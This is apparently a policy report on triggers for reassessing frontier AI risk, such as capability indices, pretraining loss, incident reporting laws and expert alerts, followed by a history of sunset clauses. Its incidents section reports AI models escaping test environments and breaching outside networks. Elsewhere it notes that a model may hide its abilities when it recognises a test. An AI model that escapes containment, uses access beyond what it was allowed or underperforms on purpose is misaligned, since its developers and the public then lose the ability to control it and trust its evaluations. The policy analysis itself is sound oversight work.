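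Effective compute is also hard to audit, because each company has to estimate its own efficiency gains. Instead of using the multiple, Anthropic's 2026 proposal for legislation would have a developer publish a new assessment whenever it released a model that was "materially more capable" in one of the four risk areas than any it had released before, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The developer would also publish a risk report at least every six months, and more often if progress sped up. These triggers track risk more directly than computing power does, but people could reasonably disagree about what "materially" means, and the developer would usually decide.

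The FRONTIER Act has a similar difficulty. A developer would have to publish a new report after a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Releasing the model's weights is one example. The definition is nearly circular, since a developer has to know that an assessment is needed to know that the rule requires one. The under secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria.

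### A trigger based on an index

A capability index would let officials set a numerical threshold instead of relying on a vague term. Suppose a government promised to assess any model that scored at least 5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the last model it assessed. If scores kept rising by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in September, the government would do an assessment about every four months.

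This trigger would be no better than a four-month schedule if progress were steady, but progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. At half today's pace, the same trigger would have fired every eight or nine months. Officials would have done fewer assessments when progress was slower and more when it sped up, without rewriting the rule.

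The trigger has to compare each new model with the last one officials assessed, not the last one released. If each release scored 4 points more than the one before, a rule that compared consecutive releases would never fire, even though three releases would add 12 points. Anthropic, for example, published scores of 130, 133 and 140 on its internal index for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. If officials had assessed only the first, the trigger would not have fired for the second, which scored 3 points higher, but would have fired for the third, which scored 10 points higher.

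A trigger's exact wording can also determine whether it fires. Claude Fable 5.2 led the previous record-holder on the public index by 5 points. If that earlier model had been the last one assessed, Fable's lead would have fired a trigger set at "at least 5 points" but not one set at "more than 5 points".

Neither result would be very certain, because the scores are estimates. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. That range is nearly 7 points wide, so an apparent gain of 5 points could be partly chance. A larger trigger would cause fewer false alarms but more misses. A false alarm leads to only one unnecessary assessment, so 5 points may still be a reasonable choice.

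A government would also have to specify which version of the index it was using. According to *Epoch AI*, an online note about the research group, Anthropic adapted the public index by adding many of its own tests, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A company that could choose between the two versions might choose one that didn't trigger an assessment.

Because a general index can hide a sudden improvement in one dangerous skill, officials could apply the same kind of rule to hacking alone. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, for example, Mythos Preview completed an average of six more steps than the next best model. A trigger set at four steps above the last assessed model would have fired even if Mythos had barely moved the general index.

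### Pretraining loss as an earlier signal

Anyone who waits for capability tests has to wait until training is nearly finished. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested using a measurement that developers can take sooner. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of documents. For each token in a test document, the model assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. The *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

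loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Lower is better. A model with a loss of 0.7 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects new and possibly transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits" that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models better. This goes further than an assessment trigger, but a government could use the same loss level just to start an assessment.

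OpenAI's figures give an idea of how often a capability-based trigger would fire. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A trigger that fired whenever the loss fell by another 0.05 would have fired about once every 27 months in the earlier period and would now fire about every four months.

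This would less clearly be an improvement. Progress on other measures of capability has not sped up as much, so the trigger may now be giving early warnings or false alarms, and researchers don't yet agree which.

Pretraining loss can also miss large improvements because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. The three Sonnet models had almost identical losses even though their scores rose by 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. He would combine tests of the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring with a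 measure of how much of the development work AI is doing.

Developers can't compare their losses directly, either. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and the loss look lower. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set, and worry more about cheating. For instance, a developer could train a capable model never to use the letter Z, so that it gives some real words a probability of zero and its loss is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. The three still support a loss-based limit as a start. The case for using loss is stronger for a trigger that only begins an assessment, provided officials also test the finished model.

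### Where capability tests fail

Capability tests become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI reports that the best score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%. Companies have since stopped reporting their MMLU results.

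Once leading models score near the top of a test, the two kinds of capability trigger fail in different ways. If the government assesses every model that scores above 85%, the trigger fires for every leading model and no longer picks out the remarkable ones. If it assesses every model that beats the last one by 5 percentage points, the trigger may never fire again after a model scores 90%, however much later models improve. The second failure is worse, because officials may assume that nothing has changed when the trigger doesn't fire.

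When models approach the top score on a test, the usual remedy is to add harder tests. An index that estimates each test's difficulty along with each model's ability allows new tests to replace old ones without restarting the scale. But writing those tests is getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure. A government could at least retire tests by a fixed rule, for example when three models have scored within 5 percentage points of the maximum.

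Tests at release miss some capabilities that emerge only later, when users find better ways to instruct the model and other companies connect it to tools the original testers didn't have. The 2024 policies partly allowed for this by counting months of progress in fine-tuning as well as computing power, and Anthropic's proposed six-monthly reports would cover models already in use. The buffer Karnofsky suggests would also leave some room for later discoveries.

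A model that recognises a test may also hide what it can do, so testers need to examine its behaviour as well as its score and be suspicious of a surprisingly poor result.

Because the American tests and thresholds are classified, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly or applied it equally to rival companies. If no model qualifies for a year, the models could be safe, the threshold could be too high, or developers might not have come forward. Even the developers may learn little, since the order has agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

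Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass or fail them, and a detailed hacking exercise might teach an attacker something. But the NSA could publish the kinds of skill it tests and the date it last changed the threshold without revealing any questions. It could also release old tests once every leading model had solved them, so outside researchers could judge whether the threshold had been set at the right level.

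## AI triggers based on incidents and expert alerts, and who decides that they have fired

Compute and capability thresholds are meant to identify a dangerous model before it does harm. An incident usually comes later, but it is harder to dismiss because something has already gone wrong. California, New York and the EU require AI developers to report serious incidents, and the EU also lets a panel of scientists issue alerts. But the laws require officials only to receive developers' reports or, at most, review them, not to reassess the risk.

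### What developers have to report

The table compares the main rules. The American rules define a catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What officials must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of model weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Review developers' reports |
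| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Receive reports, and publish yearly ones from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | Receive reports |
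| FRONTIER Act (a bill), developers | As in California, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | Developers, to an under secretary of commerce | 72 hours, or 24 to the police if lives are in imminent danger | Review developers' reports |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill), verifiers | Weak safeguards that create a present or impending catastrophic risk | The largest developers' licensed outside assessors, to the secretary of commerce | 72 hours | Consider an emergency order |

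Under New York's law, according to the reference article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. California's law has the same condition. A developer might not have to tell either state if its model escaped its control and broke into another company's network without hurting anybody.

The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, and that its sponsors shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft. Because near misses would count, the bill partly answers the objection that incident triggers come too late to protect the first victims. But near misses involving models trained with less computing power than the bill's threshold would still be left out.

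The EU's voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, so the incident in effect starts a temporary schedule.

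### From a report to an assessment

California's Office of Emergency Services "shall review" the reports that developers send and "may review" those from the public, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site. The reporting section doesn't specify what a review involves, so the office could arguably comply by reading a report and filing it.

The California Office of Emergency Services can pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public has to wait for a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. For the public, California's incident trigger therefore works much like a yearly schedule. If a developer reported an incident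 in mid-January 2027, the public might first read about it almost a year later.

New York's version may become stronger. The final text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, gives the new office power to make rules, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that an incident report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. A report this short can alert an official, but it doesn't give them enough information to assess the risk.

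The FRONTIER Act comes closest to linking incidents to assessments. The version before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the under secretary order an extra assessment of one of the largest developers after a critical safety incident, without waiting for the regular six-monthly report. The under secretary would not have to do so, and the bill sets no deadline for reviewing an incident report.

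Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, developers would report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious ones within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Those leaders and chairs could then ask for an assessment. The department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers, who know the technology best but would also benefit from a high threshold.

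Neither bill is close to passing. The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI safety bill had enough support. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would override much of the state legislation. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets.

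### The EU's qualified alert

The EU has a second trigger that doesn't depend on a developer's report. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning about a particular general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel could therefore flag some dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

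The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Panel members prepare an alert, giving the facts and their reasons. They can do this on their own initiative.
2. At least half the members plus one must approve it, which means 31 votes on a full panel.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate the alert and decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until it has a complete alert.
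4. The office either closes the alert or uses its powers, for example by demanding documents, testing the model or requiring the developer to reduce a risk.

The Commission therefore must make a decision, but it does not have to carry out a full assessment. Under the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may exercise" its powers to assess the matter after an alert. Its duty to decide within two weeks is still firmer than any duty that follows a developer's incident report.

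In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year from that August, until its own enforcement powers began, according to Bertuzzi (2025). But it didn't appoint the experts until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

No qualified alert is publicly known. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work since October without mentioning one. There could still have been an unpublished alert, because the rules on what the panel must publish don't mention alerts. The rules on pay may discourage experts from preparing alerts, since experts can be paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for an alert they prepare on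 their own initiative.

The AI Office already knew about this year's main incidents, and the panel helped with its investigation by contributing questions for the companies. The lack of an alert therefore doesn't prove that the panel has missed anything. An alert would be more valuable for a risk that officials hadn't noticed.

### How authorities reacted in 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. By 31 July, senior Commission officials were saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

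The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later, but it didn't send the companies formal requests for information until October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

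On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

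Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act doesn't cover them, the EU's rules miss incidents at the stage when an assessment would be most useful, before anyone outside the company can use the model.

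The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The agency was using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't need an AI trigger. But such an investigation is about whether a company broke the law, and it could end without anyone judging how dangerous the models are.

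The clearest event-triggered assessment came from a body with no power over either company. The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the main finding, that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control. Its immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to break safety instructions knowingly and hide what they do.

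The panel released an unedited version of the brief as world leaders met in New York. The political calendar and the triggering event probably both influenced the date, as with the updates to the International AI Safety Report.

Some American lawmakers responded by trying to change the triggers. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

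### Verifiers, whistleblowers and forecasters

The FRONTIER Act's expert trigger is more precise than the EU's because it is tied to an earlier assessment. A developer's licensed verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the under secretary if new information or an unexpected ability convinced it that its last favourable finding was no longer valid. The developer would then have a week to describe its response, and the verifier another week to judge whether that response was adequate. Officials would learn promptly that an assessment no longer held, instead of having to guess from its age.

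A verifier would have to make a 72-hour referral if it decided that a model's safeguards had failed in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary of commerce could then suspend or restrict the model. The secretary would first have to prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department had already published relevant methods.

In both cases the deadline runs from when the verifier reaches a conclusion, so a verifier that avoided reaching one would never be late. It could lose its licence if models it had approved proved unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which gives it a good reason to speak up. But the developer chooses the verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

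Employees may notice a problem before any verifier does. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but nobody has to assess the risk as a result. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could still report an incident through the confidential channel that the bill provides for the public, but the under secretary could ignore the report. Requiring a decision on employees' reports within two weeks, as for a qualified alert, would make them a real trigger.

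None of these laws and bills uses expert forecasts as a trigger. A government could, for example, ask the same forecasters every month how likely a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack is in the next year, and start an assessment if their median answer doubled. Such attacks are rare, so it might take decades to find out whether the forecasters were well calibrated.

### How many alarms would be real

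Even a good trigger can produce mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose the risk changes in an important way once in 24 months. Officials check a trigger every month. It catches 90% of real changes and fires wrongly in 5% of quiet months. Over two years, it produces on average 0.9 real alarms and 23 × 0.05 = 1.15 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.15) ≈ 44%

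Because there are 23 quiet months for every month with a real change, a 5% false alarm rate produces more than one false alarm per real change. Catching every change would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 47%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 61%.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how fast the technology moves. If important changes came every six months, the same trigger would produce 3.6 real alarms and one false alarm in two years, so 78% would be real. A trigger that wastes officials' time when used for a slow-moving technology may therefore be good enough for AI.

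Officials can spend less time on false alarms by doing a short check first. Suppose a full assessment takes 100 staff-days and the short check takes five. Suppose also that the check sends 95% of real alarms on to a full assessment and dismisses 80% of false ones. The table shows averages over two years, assuming one real change in that time.

| Method | Alarms | Full assessments | Staff-days | Chance of missing the change |
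|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 2.05 | 2.05 | 205 | 10% |
| Same trigger with a first check | 2.05 | 1.09 | 119 | 14.5% |
| More sensitive trigger with a first check | 4.43 | 1.62 | 184 | 7% |

Adding a check to the original trigger cuts the work by 42% but increases the chance of a miss, because the check sometimes dismisses a real alarm. The last row shows the check with a more sensitive trigger, which catches 98% of changes but fires wrongly in 15% of quiet months. This trigger produces more than twice as many alarms as the original, but with the check, officials still do less work and miss fewer changes than with the original trigger alone.

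The check brings these benefits only if it uses different evidence from the trigger. If a test missed an ability because the model was hiding it, repeating the test for five days wouldn't help. The check also takes time, which matters when a release is only days away. The EU's two-week evaluation of an alert could serve as such a check. WHO's emergency procedure also puts a quick report before a more demanding decision.

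### Who should decide

Someone still has to declare that a trigger has fired. The developer usually knows first, and many of the facts are in its own systems. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period begins when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer largely controls when it starts.

A company has a reason to decide that its own incident falls just outside the definition of a reportable one. After their disclosures in July, OpenAI and Anthropic faced information requests, subpoenas and the prospect of fines, all of which a rival would have avoided by keeping a similar incident secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, hiding one reportable incident for 30 days could cost a company at most $30 million in civil penalties. That is 0.6% of $5 billion, the three-year revenue a company must exceed to be in the bill's top class. Outsiders also know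 little about how companies make these decisions. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on OpenAI's framework for reporting serious incidents.

A government agency has less to lose from an alarm, can compare several companies' reports, and can demand evidence. Legislators can also question its leaders. Its usual failure is delay, especially when the politicians above it don't want to act. In September, President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. The secretary of commerce, who serves the president, would make the final decision on emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, so an administration that doubted the danger could leave a verifier's referral unanswered.

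Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that the Commerce Department would at least work in public, unlike the national security agencies. Others want oversight to be further removed from politics. Faegre Drinker reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive has called for a dedicated oversight body for frontier AI. It also cites a report that the White House may consider an independent regulator.

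Independent experts are harder for a company or minister to pressure. Members of the EU panel can't work for or have a contract with an AI developer, and they must publish declarations of interest. But 31 of the 60 members have to agree before the panel can send an alert, and the panel ranges from engineers to specialists in AI's effects on society. They are likely to agree fastest when the evidence is obvious, which is when officials least need their help. The EU could let a third of the members start the two-week check. A third can already authorise a request for a company's documents, although the AI Office can refuse it.

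An automatic rule would work even if officials were timid or disagreed with one another. For example, a law could require an assessment whenever a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Nobody could postpone the assessment to protect a company or a minister. But a company that knew the exact rule could arrange its work to avoid it, such as by having a contractor run its riskiest tests or by keeping poor records of what its models did. Under the FRONTIER Act, deception doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible because testers need to provoke bad behaviour, but it gives a developer a reason to describe an awkward incident as part of such a test.

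Governments can divide the decision about whether a trigger has fired. A developer could report the facts, an automatic rule could start a short check, and an agency could complete the check by a fixed date. If the agency closed the case, a minority of an independent panel could reopen it. The EU already has most of the necessary institutions, but its two-week limit for deciding whether to act applies only to alerts from its expert panel. The AI Office sent its requests in October. If the limit had also covered incidents that companies disclosed and had run from the day the office gained its powers, the office would have had to decide by 16 August whether to act on the July incidents.

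## Whether sunset clauses have been useful

In *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002), a study for Congress, McMurtry explained that a sunset clause typically includes an automatic end date, which forces lawmakers to decide whether to renew the programme, and guidelines for reviewing how well the programme has worked. In practice, many sunset clauses contain only the end date.

Whether a sunset clause has been useful depends on what it ends. For a duty to report, it should remove reports nobody needs without losing the ones people use. For a legal power, such as detention without charge, it should make lawmakers examine whether the power is still justified. For an alert or an emergency order, it should stop people acting on an outdated warning.

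### Clearing out reports to Congress

Congress tried to eliminate unnecessary reports on a large scale with the *Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995*. The law abolished or changed about 200 reporting duties and required the president to propose more. It also set nearly all other yearly or routine reports to end after four years, on 21 December 1999, unless Congress exempted them. The termination did not take effect until 15 May 2000, according to a note to the U.S. Code on CounselStack.

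The president's list, *Identification of Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports*, named more than 400 reports. Senators John McCain and Carl Levin sent it to the leaders of the committees that oversaw the reports and asked for objections. After 80% of the leaders replied, only 187 reports remained on the list, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Federal Reports Elimination Act of 1998* (1998). The committees had therefore saved more than half of the reports the administration considered unnecessary.

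Some of the 187 reports were easy to cut, such as one on the size and condition of California's tule elk herd. But abolishing them saved little. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, found that agencies already did little or no work on about 90% of the listed reports, and that the others cost less than $50,000 a year each, on average. It put the total saving at about $1 million in 1999 and less than $500,000 a year after that, partly because the 1995 law was about to end most of the reports anyway.

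The 1995 law also ended the legal requirement for reports that people valued. The requirement for the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on monetary policy lapsed in May 2000, and Congress restored it that December. Congress did not exempt the yearly report on the finances of the Social Security pension funds until March 2004, when it also exempted several others, according to a legal note on CustomsMobile. Neither gap did much harm, because the Federal Reserve and the pension trustees kept publishing anyway. Officials who disliked a report could have used the gap to drop it. The intelligence agencies' public hearing, which also depended on custom, was not held in 2020.

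The number of reports kept growing after the clear-out, which covered only duties on a list from 1993. Congress's auditors counted 377 recurring reports in 1920 and 759 in 1970. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026) found 3,297 reporting duties on the House clerk's list as of July 2026. These counts may follow different rules, but the trend is clear. Agencies had filed only 1,057 reports in the official public repository since it opened in October 2023. The list and the repository share no reference numbers, so a lawmaker deciding whether to renew a report may struggle to find out whether Congress ever received it.

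In 2015 Congress tried again, this time only with the Pentagon. Under *Section 1080 of the FY 2016 NDAA, Public Law 114-92*, every report that a yearly defence act had required as of April 2015 would end two years after the act passed. A year after passing it, Congress exempted some of these reports and gave others until 31 December 2021. According to the Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018), 29 of the reports about defence purchasing had ended by November 2017, and 28 had received the later date. The panel, a group of experts set up by Congress, then examined the 28 individually and recommended abolishing most of them.

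The panel also explains why earlier attempts achieved little. In 1986 Congress abolished 71% of the reports that agencies had given an adequate reason for ending, but only 10% of the others. In 2003 the Pentagon asked to drop or change 183 reports, and Congress mostly refused because the Pentagon couldn't show that they cost more than they were worth. An end date doesn't produce this evidence by itself. *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements*, by Brass, Wilhelm and Marchsteiner, describes bills that would have made agencies justify each report they wanted to end or change.

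The panel proposed that new defence reports expire after five years unless Congress decided otherwise, and that Congress receive a yearly notice of those about to expire. The notice would take little effort and would help Congress avoid losing a valued report by accident.

### State agencies that have to justify themselves

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976. Under the law, each regulatory agency would close on a set date unless the legislature renewed it after a review. Within about five years, 36 states had adopted similar laws, but around a dozen later repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and mostly ended small licensing boards, whose closure saved little money.

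Texas kept its sunset law. The permanent staff of its Sunset Advisory Commission study each agency, usually once every 12 years, and publish recommendations before the legislature votes. These reviews have led to the abolition of dozens of agencies, and the commission says they have saved the state many times what they cost. That claim relies on estimates of what the commission's own recommendations would save, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with states that have no such reviews would be.

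Politicians can exploit a sunset deadline even when the review is well run. In 2017 the Texas legislature finished its regular session without renewing the state's medical board, which licenses doctors. Nobody seriously wanted to abolish the board, but the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had held back the renewal to force a special session on other bills, including one restricting which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the board that summer.

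### Counter-terrorism powers

Governments often attach end dates to powers they adopt in a hurry after an attack. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974. Its powers would end after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament renewed them repeatedly, and successive versions of the law lasted until a permanent one replaced them more than 25 years later.

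A later British power did end on its expiry date. From 2006, police could hold a terrorism suspect for up to 28 days before charge, double the previous limit, but Parliament had to renew the longer limit every year. In July 2010 a new government renewed it for only six months while it reviewed its counter-terrorism powers, with oversight from a former chief prosecutor. Police had not held anyone for more than 14 days since 2007. In January 2011 ministers let the limit fall back to 14 days. The end date helped because ministers could give up the power without passing a law, and the short extension gave the reviewers time to work.

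The American record is more mixed. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two new end dates. The government was secretly using one of these two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed that provision in 2010 and 2011, when the public and many lawmakers did not know about the programme.

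Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed the bulk collection programme in 2013. When the power behind it next came up for renewal, in 2015, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a short extension. The power lapsed briefly, and in June Congress passed a law ending bulk collection. The end date gave critics leverage they would not have had against a permanent law, but they could use it only once they knew what the government was doing. Congress had approved earlier renewals under the same kind of deadline but with much less information.

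Lawmakers can ignore a good review, as they did in Australia. In 2005 its parliament gave police powers to detain people to prevent an attack and to restrict suspects' movements, and set both powers to expire after ten years. In 2012 the independent monitor of security laws recommended abolishing the detention power. The government instead asked in 2014 for another ten years. A parliamentary committee persuaded it to accept an end date in 2018, but parliament has since extended the powers several times. The reviews and end dates led to shorter extensions and some changes, but did not end the powers.

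### A cyber law that keeps running out

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is especially relevant to risk assessment because it affects what assessors know. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), it allows the federal government to collect and distribute information about cyber threats, and companies to share it voluntarily with the government and one another. The law limits companies' legal liability for sharing and exempts what they share from public records requests. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may advise it not to disclose an attack, and officials lose a warning that could have triggered an assessment.

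Congress set CISA 2015 to expire on 30 September 2025. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the law had helped companies and government share warnings, according to Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*. Congress let the law lapse despite this favourable review.

| End date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law lapsed, and Congress restored it on 12 November |
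| 30 January 2026 | The law lapsed again, and Congress restored it on 3 February |
| 30 September 2026 | A stopgap spending measure moved the end date to 11 December |
| 11 December 2026 | On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap with an extension |

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* reports that the law was first revived in the bill that reopened the federal government. The next renewal, in February, lasted longest but changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The September extension was again part of a spending package, as *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports. These renewals therefore required little new thinking about how companies should share warnings,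 even though AI had greatly changed the threat since 2015.

The February law also applied retroactively to the original end date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This helped companies that had shared warnings during the gap, but not those that had stayed silent because they couldn't know what Congress would do later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that the short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law or to make long-term plans.

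The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, who now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His use of a deadline in 2015 helped to reform the expiring power, but this time the result has been more than a year of short extensions.

Paul's opponents include the Trump administration, which has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. In November, business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and electricity companies were among the industries that wanted the protection to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense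 authorization*).

The House's latest stopgap bill would fund the government until 19 March 2027, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). By then Paul will no longer chair the committee, which may make a longer renewal easier. Unless that bill or another extends the law, it will expire on 11 December.

### When lawmakers do nothing

If lawmakers fail to decide by the end date, the best default depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a rule is still worth having when its end date arrives. Let L be the yearly cost of losing a useful rule, and W the yearly cost of keeping a useless one. Letting the rule end by default is the better choice if:

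(1 − p) × W > p × L

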